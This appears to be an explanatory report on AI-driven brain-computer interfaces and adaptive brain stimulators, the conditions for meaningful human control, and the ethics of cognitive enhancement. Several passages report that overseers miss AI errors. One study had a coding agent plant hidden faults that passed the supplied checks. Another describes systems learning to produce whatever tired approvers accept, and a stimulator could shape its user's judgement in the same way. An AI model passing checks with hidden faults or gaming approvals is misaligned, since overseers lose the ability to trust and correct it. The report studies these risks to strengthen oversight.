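# Human oversight of AI-assisted neurotechnology and cognitive enhancement

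## How AI reads and changes brain activity

Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) assessment for Congress, describes BCIs as systems in the brain or on the head that let people control computers, robots and other devices. Neurostimulation changes brain activity with electrical, magnetic or ultrasonic energy. Its best-known form is deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and a battery-powered unit sends pulses through them.

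For most of their history, stimulators ran on settings that a clinician chose at one appointment and left unchanged until the next. AI software can now estimate what a person is trying to do, fill in missing parts of a recording and, in some stimulators, change the pulse strength within a fraction of a second. No one could approve each of these steps individually.

### One signal, from cortex to glove

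NEO, a BCI from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp things, has all the parts of the chain in a fairly simple form. When a person with such an injury tries to close a hand, the brain still produces the command, but the damaged cord no longer carries it properly to the muscles. NEO's sensor is a set of electrodes on the dura mater, the outer layer of tissue around the brain, connected to a coin-sized implant in the skull (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026, *ICYMI*). *The first invasive brain-machine interface medical device approved for market*, a news item on the Chinese regulator's decision, lists a transceiver for the signals, decoding software and an air-driven glove among the remaining parts.

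The decoder is the algorithm that estimates an intention or a brain state from the recorded signals. It can only estimate, because no electrode records an intention. It works from measurements such as the strength of particular rhythms over the motor cortex, which weaken when a person tries to move. *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a review by Lu and Miao (2026), lists this weakening as the usual signal for BCIs in stroke rehabilitation. From such measurements, a decoder can compute the probability that the user (the person whose brain the device records or stimulates) wants to grasp something. If a glove closes the user's hand when that probability passes a threshold, someone has to choose the threshold. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 would make the hand close by accident less often, but the hand would also fail to close more often when the user does want to grasp something.

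Many systems then add an assistance layer, in which AI completes, corrects or carries out what the decoder has only partly recovered. In a speech BCI, a language model can turn an uncertain string of sounds into a fluent sentence, which may include a word the user never intended. The next stage is the output, which for NEO is the movement of the glove.

The last link is feedback, in which the user sees the hand close, or fail to close, and adjusts the next attempt. A 40-year-old man named Dong, who had lost his grip in a car accident, received the implant in November 2024 and practised for at least six hours a day, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). A month later he lifted a cup with the glove. Eventually, after the implant was removed, he wrote his name without the glove, steadying his right hand with his left. The hospital that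 led the trial reports better grasping in all 32 participants, and lasting signs of change in the nervous system in some of them. It describes no comparison group, and that much practice might have helped without the implant, though Dong's recovery had stalled for four years beforehand. If the hospital is even partly right, using a device that only records brain activity can still change the brain.

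### The same chain with a stimulator at the end

In a stimulator, the decoder's estimate goes to a controller instead of the glove. The controller is an algorithm that uses the estimate to select the stimulation to deliver. The standard example is adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which the device adjusts the strength of its stimulation in response to recorded brain signals.

In Parkinson's disease, electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, pick up the combined electrical activity of nearby cells. The software measures how much of that activity falls in the beta band, between 13 and 30 cycles a second, because high beta power tends to accompany slowness and stiffness. A common controller raises the stimulation when beta power is above an upper threshold, reduces it when beta power is below a lower one, and leaves it unchanged in between. Lu and Miao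 put the delay from signal to response at roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. The device then measures again, and the new measurement includes the effects of the last adjustment.

Other controllers make finer corrections. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, an old tool of industrial engineering, starts from the error e(t), the gap between the measured signal and its target, and computes

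$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where u(t) is the adjustment to the stimulation. The three terms respond to how large the gap is now, how much of it has built up over time, and how fast it is changing. The constants K set how strongly the device reacts to each. Engineers have used PID control in stimulators for chronic pain, which measure the spinal cord's response to each pulse and correct the next one within about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

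All of these are closed loops, in which the device measures, acts, measures the result and adjusts. Conventional DBS is an open loop because it delivers the prescribed pulses whatever the brain is doing. An important difference for oversight is that NEO's loop requires the user's attention and adaptive DBS's does not. A NEO user who dislikes what the glove did will notice and can try something else, while a person with adaptive DBS may feel its effects without noticing that a setting changed.

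### Recording, stimulating, implants and headsets

Two distinctions sort most devices: whether they stimulate, and whether they sit inside the body.

| | Inside the body | Outside the body |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | NEO; Neuralink's implant | Headbands that score concentration |
| Stimulates on fixed settings | Conventional DBS | Weak direct current through the scalp |
| Records and adjusts its own stimulation | Adaptive DBS; responsive stimulators for epilepsy | Magnetic pulses timed by scalp recordings |

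Implants get a much better signal but require surgery, and their designs differ considerably. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, distinguishes electrodes that penetrate the brain, electrodes on its surface and devices in its veins, and treats stimulation as an additional exposure with any of them. Tu finds the safety evidence hard to compare across designs because patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu also lists an easily overlooked harm, which is that people can lose a function they have come to depend on.

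Headsets avoid surgery but are less precise than implants. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation* that wearables cannot reach deep brain structures. Movement also easily contaminates the signal from the gel-free electrodes that suit everyday wear. An implant requires a surgeon and a hospital, whereas a headband can be delivered by post.

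Even a headset without a stimulator can change brain activity, so not all such headsets can be classed as harmless recording devices. In a Columbia University study, unresponsive intensive-care patients raised and lowered the pitch of a beeping tone through EEG electrodes, according to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026). The electrodes delivered no current, but the tone gave patients live feedback on their own brain activity to work with. Some sleep systems change brain activity without any effort from the user. They detect the slow waves of deep sleep by EEG and play quiet sounds in time with them, which strengthens the waves and can improve recall the next day. Lu and Miao say that several laboratories have replicated the method.

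### Where the AI is

Machine learning has made the most difference in decoding. Lu and Miao report that deep learning models increasingly outperform older signal processing at recovering complex brain states. However, clinicians often cannot tell why a model reached a particular estimate. Completing the decoder's output is a separate task. The decoder works from the recording, while a language model also draws on what people usually say and so adds material of its own.

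Most automatic brain stimulation in patients today follows a simple rule. The responsive stimulators now used for epilepsy, for example, deliver a pulse when a detected pattern crosses a threshold. Researchers have built controllers that plan several steps ahead, and others that learn by trial and error from the results of their own actions (reinforcement learning). Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues say that these rarely run in real time in humans because they require too much computation. An implant's computing power is limited because it has a small battery and must not heat the surrounding tissue. Simple rules are easier to check, but they still need oversight, because a rule that acts on a misleading signal thousands of times a day can do a lot of harm.

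An AI decoder can also start from other people's recordings. It may then need less calibration for each new patient, which gives developers a strong reason to pool data. The Shanghai team behind the NEO trial has started an alliance to collect recordings from implants and train its own AI model on them. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, treats this pooling as a governance problem separate from the protection of any one person's data. That seems right, because once many devices share a model, one patient's recordings affect how other patients' devices behave, as does every update to the model.

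### From treatment to augmentation

In November 2026, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), the publication places uses of these devices on a range with five points: treatment, restoration, assistance, optimisation and augmentation. In the ordinary sense of the words, treatment acts on an illness, restoration brings back a lost ability, and assistance works around an ability that has not come back. Optimisation improves a healthy person's abilities within the normal range, and augmentation extends them beyond it.

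A single headset can sit at different points, depending on its purpose, its user and the setting. Take one EEG headset and change only the use:

- A clinic times magnetic pulses by it to treat a patient's depression. That is treatment.
- A stroke patient tries to move a weak arm, and the headset triggers electrical stimulation of the muscles so that the movement may return. That is restoration. (In the trial evidence that Lu and Miao cite, BCI training of this sort gained patients about 3.3 points more on a 66-point scale of arm function, which is real but modest.)
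- Someone who will not regain the movement operates a computer with it. That is assistance.
- An office worker wears it to keep concentration up through the afternoon. That is optimisation.
- A technician with both hands full runs an additional machine with it. If that lets the technician do more than any unaided person could, it is augmentation.

The start-up Cerebionics is building a portable BCI for people whose hands, eyes or voice are already busy, according to Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026).

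A single implant can serve more than one purpose. The German company CorTec gave a stroke patient an implant to help recover movement, and the patient then used the same electrodes to control a computer. In Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, CorTec's chief executive says that, to the company's knowledge, no single implant had done both in one person before. An ethics board that approved the device for rehabilitation would not have examined its use for controlling a computer.

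The range sorts uses by how they affect the wearer's abilities, but some uses have little to do with those abilities. Organisations are testing BCIs that monitor workers in aviation and mining for fatigue and give the information to their employers. Nexithon Technologies argues persuasively that the present harms lie in this kind of monitoring, well before anyone becomes superhuman.

### What exists in late 2026

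Adaptive stimulators are the most established part of the field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved a responsive stimulator for epilepsy, and Lu and Miao cite a median 82% fall in seizures after three years among 324 patients. Closed-loop spinal cord stimulators for pain are approved in the US and Europe. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is also approved in Europe. The FDA approved Medtronic's system in February 2025, although Lu and Miao still list the treatment as investigational in the US.

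BCIs that turn brain activity into commands are further behind. In March 2026, China approved NEO, the first such implant to reach the market anywhere. The approval covers only people with spinal cord injuries who still have some movement in the upper arm, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. NEO had not yet been used outside trials, and China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) reported at the time that the company expected to treat its first patient outside them later in the year. Scientific American also reported that no BCI had approval for commercial use in the US. That is true of implants that control a computer or a limb, but it can mislead readers who count adaptive stimulators as BCIs.

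The American companies are still running trials. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to begin what the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the US, a late-stage study that could support an application for approval. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then, and the implant remains investigational (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Paradromics, which records from individual neurons to turn intended speech into digital communication, is at an earlier stage and received permission in October to recruit nationwide.

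Consumer headsets are already on sale, and companies that make consumer neurotechnology now outnumber those that make medical neurotechnology. The affordable devices can distinguish only broad states, such as how alert, focused or meditative a person is, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Navigating the neurotechnology frontier*. Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) warns that large investors and technology companies can hype these products regardless of what they actually do.

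RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations found that no BCI on the market has shown robust augmentation beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions. That is compatible with the sleep experiments, because a better memory score after a night in a laboratory doesn't show that a product would work at home for months. The experts they consulted expect the first real gains in the control of external devices, with improvements in thinking or mood coming much later. The report gives no dates and draws on nine interviews and one workshop, so this order is probably more reliable than any timetable inferred from it.

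Existing devices already present the central difficulty, which is that the device changes the user, who is often the person best placed to oversee it. An overseer is anyone whose job is to supervise the system, whether a clinician, the manufacturer, a regulator or the user. Of these, only the user is there all day and can feel what the device does. Lu and Miao describe a patient with severe depression whose implant stimulated one part of the brain whenever it detected a pattern tied to that patient's symptoms in another. The depression lifted quickly and stayed away. If a doctor asks such a patient whether the stimulation is too strong, the answer will depend on the patient's mood, confidence and sense of what is normal, all of which the stimulation has helped to produce. The answer may be sound, but the patient might give the same one if the setting were wrong in a way that felt good, and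 neither the patient nor the doctor could tell the difference from the answer alone.

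## What meaningful human control requires of a brain device

The presence of a patient and a doctor is not much of a safeguard if neither can tell from the patient's answer whether a stimulator is set correctly. A brain device needs meaningful human control, which means that it must respond to relevant human reasons and that someone must be able to trace its actions to a person who can answer for them. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it gained wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, writers in that debate came to insist on the word "meaningful" because a human presence guarantees little when a system acts faster than people can follow.

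### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it is the person's own and would have responded to a strong reason to act otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements accordingly.

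The requirement that a system respond to human reasons is called tracking. A system tracks those reasons if its behaviour would change when they, or the facts that bear on them, changed. Good results do not show that a system does this. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It did well on new photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An adaptive stimulator could fail in the same way. Suppose its controller raises the current whenever beta power is high, and one patient's beta power also rises for reasons unrelated to stiffness. The device might do well in a clinic where only stiffness varied, then stimulate needlessly at home. A test of tracking therefore has to vary factors that should not affect the device's behaviour as well as those that should.

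Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others can legitimately hold them to account for those effects. These two kinds of understanding can easily end up in different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Understanding could be divided in the same way between the engineers who built a decoder and the neurologist who prescribes it.

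Neither condition requires anyone to intervene at the moment the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes this kind of control as depending more on how well a system's behaviour follows its controller's reasons than on direct causal influence. The account can therefore be used for a device that acts several times a second.

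Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system must track, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. A headset that monitors miners for fatigue could track the employer's reasons perfectly but not the miners'. When a device acts on someone's brain, it seems that person's reasons should come first, but this is a moral judgement that does not follow from the tracking condition.

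### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act approaches the problem through the abilities of the overseer. It covers high-risk AI systems, and the duties for these begin in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply such a system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

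- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Some requirements of meaningful human control do not fit a brain device well. Nobody can take back a pulse of current the way a doctor can cross out an AI's mistaken diagnosis. Switching the device off is not always safe either, because the patient's symptoms may return.

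Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more systematic standard. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

- **Causal power:** some action open to the overseer would make a real difference.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
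- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on that action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

On this account, someone with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer must also want to do the job properly. These qualities come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

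Sterz and colleagues found two gaps when they compared these conditions with Article 14. The article contains little that corresponds to the condition of fitting intentions, because the law deals with conduct more than with motives. It also requires overseers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. That omission matters a good deal for a brain device, because the input is a faint electrical signal that a displaced electrode, or a clenched jaw under a headset, can corrupt. An overseer who sees only the output may never learn that the signal was corrupted.

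### How supervisors miss things

People who supervise automated systems often accept output that is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was fictitious and made errors often, so the results show how strong the bias can be but don't measure how often it does harm in hospitals.

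The effect is smaller in some settings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, trainee radiologists made the correct decision about what to do next 84.0% of the time with correct AI advice and 67.3% of the time with wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably prevent these errors, since explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

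People who miss an error may also feel sure that they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had the agent produce code with a hidden fault that the supplied checks did not catch. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

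A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they give little reason to expect that an occasional obvious malfunction will keep users watchful.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears people down. Overseers who approve one request after another stop reading them, which the field calls approval fatigue, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve weak work, and a system trained on those approvals learns to produce more of what tired people approve. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier research and concerns software agents,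 but a brain stimulator that learned from its user's ratings could develop the same problem.

Nobody in these studies was supervising a brain device. A device user has a much stronger personal stake than a laboratory volunteer, which may help. But a person with an adaptive stimulator has no image to recheck, unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram.

### 345,600 decisions a day

Closed-loop devices also leave no time for approval. Across all the devices that Lu and Miao compare, the delay from signal to response runs from about 50 to about 600 milliseconds. For a device that makes one decision every 250 milliseconds,

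$$\frac{86{,}400\ \text{seconds per day}}{0.25\ \text{seconds per decision}} = 345{,}600\ \text{decisions per day}$$

If a device made four decisions per second and a person needed only one second to approve each, approving a single day's decisions would take 96 hours. Between two clinic visits 90 days apart, the device would make about 31 million decisions. The exact count depends on the device, since the delay in a loop is not the same as the interval between its decisions, and many decisions are to leave things unchanged. But even a device that makes one decision every 600 milliseconds makes 144,000 a day.

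So control has to sit somewhere other than the individual decision. People can exercise it in four places:

- **Goals.** Someone decides what the controller should achieve, such as less stiffness without involuntary movements.
- **Operating limits.** These are the range of actions within which the AI may act without asking a person. A clinician who allows a current between, say, 1.5 and 3 milliamps has made one decision that constrains all 31 million.
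- **Stopping.** Someone can halt the device, or return it to fixed settings, when it misbehaves.
- **Review.** Someone looks at what the device did over a period and at how the user fared, and changes the goals or the limits.

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) gives a philosophical reason to accept this division of labour. Richter separates operational autonomy (roughly, reacting to circumstances), strategic autonomy (weighing outcomes and adapting plans) and moral autonomy, which involves responsibility and which machines lack. People already do many things on the lower levels with little thought, and Richter argues that they can delegate those levels to a device without threatening their moral autonomy. That is plausible as long as what happens on the lower levels doesn't affect the moral level, but with a stimulator it may.

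### Testing a device against the four conditions

**Causal power** requires an off switch that works even when the rest of the device fails. *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (Afina, 2019) calls for users to have an unconditional power to override an AI-connected brain interface. Sterz and colleagues warn of pseudo-options, which only seem to influence the system. If a paralysed person gives every command through a BCI, including the command to stop, a decoder failure also disables the stop command, leaving the user without causal power when it is needed. The stop needs a separate route, such as a switch worked by whatever movement remains, or one within a carer's reach.

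Overseers also seem to sense when they have no real choice. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, which involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. If a manufacturer names the user as an overseer but provides no usable controls, the user may therefore be less engaged as well as powerless.

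**Knowledge** can fail at several points. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. A stimulator might log every adjustment but show the user none of them. It might display them in an app the user has no reason to open. Or a clinician might see that the average current had risen by a fifth in a month but be unable to tell whether the disease had progressed, an electrode had moved or the decoder had become less accurate. Providing more data would help with the first problem but could make the relevant information harder to detect.

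An overseer can lack **self-control** even when the device has no fault. Sterz and colleagues give severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances and an active seizure as examples. A responsive stimulator for epilepsy matters most when a seizure is starting, which is when its user may be least able to supervise it. Other devices run while the user is asleep. Few people would object to either arrangement, but the user's control over such a device has to come from earlier choices, as the tracing condition allows.

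**Fitting intentions** are in doubt when an overseer has a conflicting role. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct an AI's unfairness to the others. Brain devices create many such conflicts. A company that reviews its own decoder for faults also wants to sell it, and a researcher who decides whether a participant should continue also wants a complete trial. Even the user has a conflict between enjoying the effects of stimulation now and guarding against harm that develops slowly.

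### When the device changes its overseer

Unlike the devices discussed so far, one that stimulates the brain can make oversight circular, because it can affect the judgement its user relies on to control it. This can undermine three of the four conditions while leaving causal power apparently intact. The off switch still works, but the user may no longer notice a reason to press it (knowledge), manage to act on that reason (self-control) or want to (intentions).

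A toy model shows why asking the user may not be enough. Let R be the rating the user gives the device at stimulation strength s. Split it into W, how well the device serves the user by standards the user held before treatment, and B, whatever the stimulation adds to the rating by lifting mood or confidence:

$$R(s) = W(s) + B(s)$$

Suppose that raising the stimulation by one step lowers W by 1 point and raises B by 2. The rating rises by 1 although the user is worse off. A clinician who relies on the rating will turn the stimulation up, and the higher rating at the next visit will be a reason to turn it up again. The clinician therefore needs some evidence of W that does not depend on the user's present judgement, such as a memory test, a partner's account of the past month, or a note of what the user hoped for before the device was switched on. The model is too simple when treatment is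 meant to lift mood, because part of B is then the benefit, and no test can cleanly separate the two.

Circularity also undermines the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare tracking to a column of mercury that follows the temperature of a room. A thermometer that heated the room until it matched the reading would always be right but useless. Similarly, a stimulator's behaviour might agree perfectly with its user's wishes because it had shaped them. An evaluator who checked only for agreement would pass it. Tracking requires that the device would still have followed the user's wishes if they had been the opposite.

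Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory underlies this account, list direct manipulation of the brain and potent drugs among the factors that can excuse a person from responsibility, because the person's decisions may no longer respond to reasons. This excuse cannot apply to everyone with a brain stimulator. A person may respond to reasons just as well as before with a stimulator that relieves stiffness, and better than before with one that relieves severe depression.

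A clinician also learns little about whether stimulation changed a patient's desires by seeing that the patient behaves competently. Richter discusses a good person who has been brainwashed into doing wrong, and who still acts intentionally and plans effectively but is not morally responsible. A patient whose desires were changed by stimulation could likewise reason clearly about how to satisfy them.

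Rainey and Erden (2020), in *Correcting the Brain?*, imagine an extreme form of the problem, a closed-loop psychiatric device that creates a chosen brain state and then maintains it. Someone sets the target when calibrating the system, and the algorithm reinforces it from then on. The user might find the original decision "sealed off from revision", because the device may prevent the states in which a person would reconsider it.

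Rainey and Erden reason from how such a device would work, not from an actual case. They also assume a tighter link between brain states and mental states than anyone has established. Most present devices respond to a narrow signal, such as beta power or the pattern of an approaching seizure, and cannot single out second thoughts. However, there are clinical reports of altered judgement during stimulation, and these bear directly on whether a patient's consent remains valid.

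### Drugs, sleep and education change judgement too

Brain devices may not seem special in altering the judgement of the people who oversee them. An antidepressant alters the mood of the patient who reports on it. A bad night can make a person reckless, and an education can permanently change what someone values, yet nobody considers graduates unfit to judge their schooling. If altered judgement disqualified an overseer, no one would qualify. The untreated brain is not a neutral reference point either, since severe depression also distorts a person's view of what is worth doing.

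This reply shows that a person receiving stimulation can still oversee the device, at least partly. It would be wrong, and insulting, to disregard a patient's opinion because an implant helped to form it. But the comparisons are looser than they appear. Education works largely by offering reasons, which a student can examine and reject. Drugs are closer to stimulation because both act on the brain without giving reasons, but a tablet does not measure its effect and correct for it. If a user's growing doubts came with a change in brain activity that a controller treated as an error, the controller would counteract the doubts thousands of times before the next appointment. This remains hypothetical, but it becomes more realistic as developers move from targeting tremor to targeting mood.

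The comparison with drugs also supports outside oversight. Doctors do not rely on a heavily sedated patient to decide whether the sedation is too deep. Rainey and Erden point out that with drugs and ordinary DBS, a clinician repeatedly observes, discusses, treats and then discusses again. A closed-loop device can take over the observing and treating, and the discussion may drop out. But a clinic can keep the discussion going by scheduling regular reviews of an adaptive stimulator, with the option to change its targets at each one. How "sealed off" a device becomes therefore depends heavily on how people organise its use.

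What the reply leaves unanswered is how anyone would find out that a particular user's judgement had shifted for the worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several safeguards that keep working when an overseer's judgement declines, and three of them adapt well to brain devices:

- Role separation puts the review in the hands of someone who gains nothing from a good result.
- Audits re-examine past decisions against the raw record.
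- Canaries are known errors that someone plants to see whether the overseer catches them. In this field they belong in the logs that clinicians review, never in live stimulation.

The timing of decisions also matters. Before stimulation begins, the user can agree to operating limits, say what would count as an unwelcome change, and name someone to consult if it appears. Later outcomes then trace back at least partly to a choice the user made with a fair account of the risk, before the device could affect their brain. If nobody mentioned the risk, the user is more like a driver whose tea someone else drugged, and responsibility traces to whoever should have disclosed it.

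A user's request for less stimulation should also be easier to grant than a request for more. It should take effect unless stopping would be dangerous, because a needless reduction is usually easy to undo. A request for more should wait for some evidence besides the user's word, because a harmful loop would lead the user to ask for more.

### Who can oversee what

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight tracks how an AI performs across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. One person can be both a user and an overseer, but they stress that oversight needs explicit assignment and training, which a patient sent home with an implant and a leaflet has not received. The table adapts their layers to brain devices. None of the overseers in it works as fast as the controller, and each has a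 blind spot that another can partly cover.

| Overseer | Can oversee | Timescale | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether an output was intended; how stimulation feels; when to stop | Seconds to days | Slow changes, including changes in the user's own judgement |
| Clinician | Goals and operating limits for one patient; effects on symptoms and behaviour | Weeks to months, mostly at visits | Daily life between visits |
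| Manufacturer | Design of the decoder and controller; faults that recur across many devices | Before release, then days to months | What a particular user values; faults that are costly to admit |
| Regulator | Whether the evidence justifies the use; whether the manufacturer's own checks work | Before approval, then months to years | Individual patients; problems that nobody reports |

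## Deciding whether enhancing a mind is an acceptable purpose

A device can meet every condition for meaningful human control and still serve a purpose that nobody should have approved, so a review board has to judge the purpose before the controls. Judging the purpose rarely takes long for a Parkinson's disease treatment, but it is much harder for cognitive enhancement, which means raising a mental capacity, such as attention or memory, beyond what treating an illness requires.

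In a hypothetical proposal, a company wants to test a headset on healthy adults for six months. The headset estimates attention from EEG and, when attention drops, passes a weak current through the scalp until attention recovers. An AI model trained on data from 10,000 earlier users sets the attention level the headset maintains. The board can approve the trial, refuse it or attach conditions.

### The case for approving it

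The philosopher Julian Savulescu defends enhancement on the basis of its benefits. In one of his examples, a child has an exceptional intellect but needs a cheap dietary supplement to keep it. The parents don't bother to provide it, and the child's intellect falls to an ordinary level. Most people would say these parents did wrong. The same supplement would make another child's ordinary intellect exceptional, but that child's parents don't bother either. Both children end up with an ordinary intellect, so Savulescu concludes that both sets of parents did wrong. Someone who thinks that losing an ability is worse than never gaining it can reject this conclusion. The choice in the example is also easy because the supplement, unlike any brain implant, is cheap and apparently harmless.

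Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane define an enhancement as a change in a person's biology or psychology that raises their chances of a good life in their circumstances. Treatment then counts as one kind of enhancement. A board that accepted this definition would ask of both whether the person's life is likely to go better.

Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), compare new methods of enhancement with schooling, coffee and written notes, which all improve how people think and which few people object to. They suggest judging the risks of a new method against risks society already lets adults take, such as mountain climbing or horse riding. That comparison favours the headset far more than an implant. It also supports an argument from freedom, because an adult who may risk their life climbing a mountain should presumably be allowed a similar risk with their own mind.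 The argument is strongest for a device whose effects the user can review and reverse, and weaker for one that might change whether the user wants to stop.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord offer a test for whether an objection to enhancement rests only on attachment to the way things are. Anyone who thinks that raising people's capacity for attention would be bad should say whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, they should explain why the present level is best.

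Sometimes there is such an explanation. Bostrom and Sandberg ask elsewhere why, if a change would be so useful, people have not already evolved it. The answer may support using the device, since human attention evolved long before anyone had to watch a screen for eight hours. It may instead reveal a drawback, since a person who is never distracted may not notice smoke. The company should have to answer this question for its device.

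In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Allen Buchanan treats literacy and science as past enhancements whose benefits spread through society, well beyond the people who had them first. Reading, for example, is more useful when other people can read. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) describe similar hopes for BCIs, such as better cooperation on curing disease and limiting climate change, but doubt the more ambitious ones. The brain adapts well to unfamiliar input, so adding a new sense might be fairly easy, but holding two conversations at once would probably require reorganising the whole brain.

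Gains of this kind would not show up in a six-month trial. They are a reason to fund research, but they give a board little reason to accept extra risk to any one participant.

### What critics fear, and the replies

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He argues that talents are partly gifts and that the drive to master them erodes humility and solidarity. People who believe they engineered their success have less reason to help the less lucky than people who credit luck. Buchanan replies that someone can want to improve one ability without wanting to master everything. Illness is also unchosen, and hardly anyone thinks humility requires leaving it untreated. Sandel answers that medicine restores natural functioning rather than overriding it, so his objection needs a firm line between treatment and enhancement. The objection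 is also hard to apply to an individual volunteer, who could use an attention headset with any attitude.

Sandel has a related worry about responsibility, which Gordon and Seth explain as the problem of "hyperagency": the more power people have over how their lives go, the fewer excuses they have for mistakes. That isn't always bad, since a surgeon with better instruments also has fewer excuses, and patients are better off. But Gordon and Seth also describe the opposite danger, that a device misreads its user's intentions without the user noticing. An air traffic controller who wore the headset could face both problems, because they might be held to a higher standard of vigilance and then blamed for a lapse that the model caused.

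In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas argues that people whose traits someone else designed, such as children whose parents chose their genes, may be unable to see their lives as their own or themselves as the designer's equals. An adult who chooses a headset is not in that position. A child whose parents chose it would be closer to it, although parents also shape children through schooling, and a headset can be removed. The argument regains some force for adults if the company can change the headset's target in a later update, because the company would then be reshaping users' mental habits in a way they had not agreed to.

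Whether enhancement makes people inauthentic depends on what a true self is, and Gordon and Seth distinguish several views. If the true self is a fixed core of traits, altering those traits threatens it. If being true to oneself means living by values one has endorsed on reflection, a person who endorses the device remains authentic. On another view, which is gaining ground in consciousness research, there is no single stable self to betray, though a device might speed up changes in a person or steer those changes to suit its maker.

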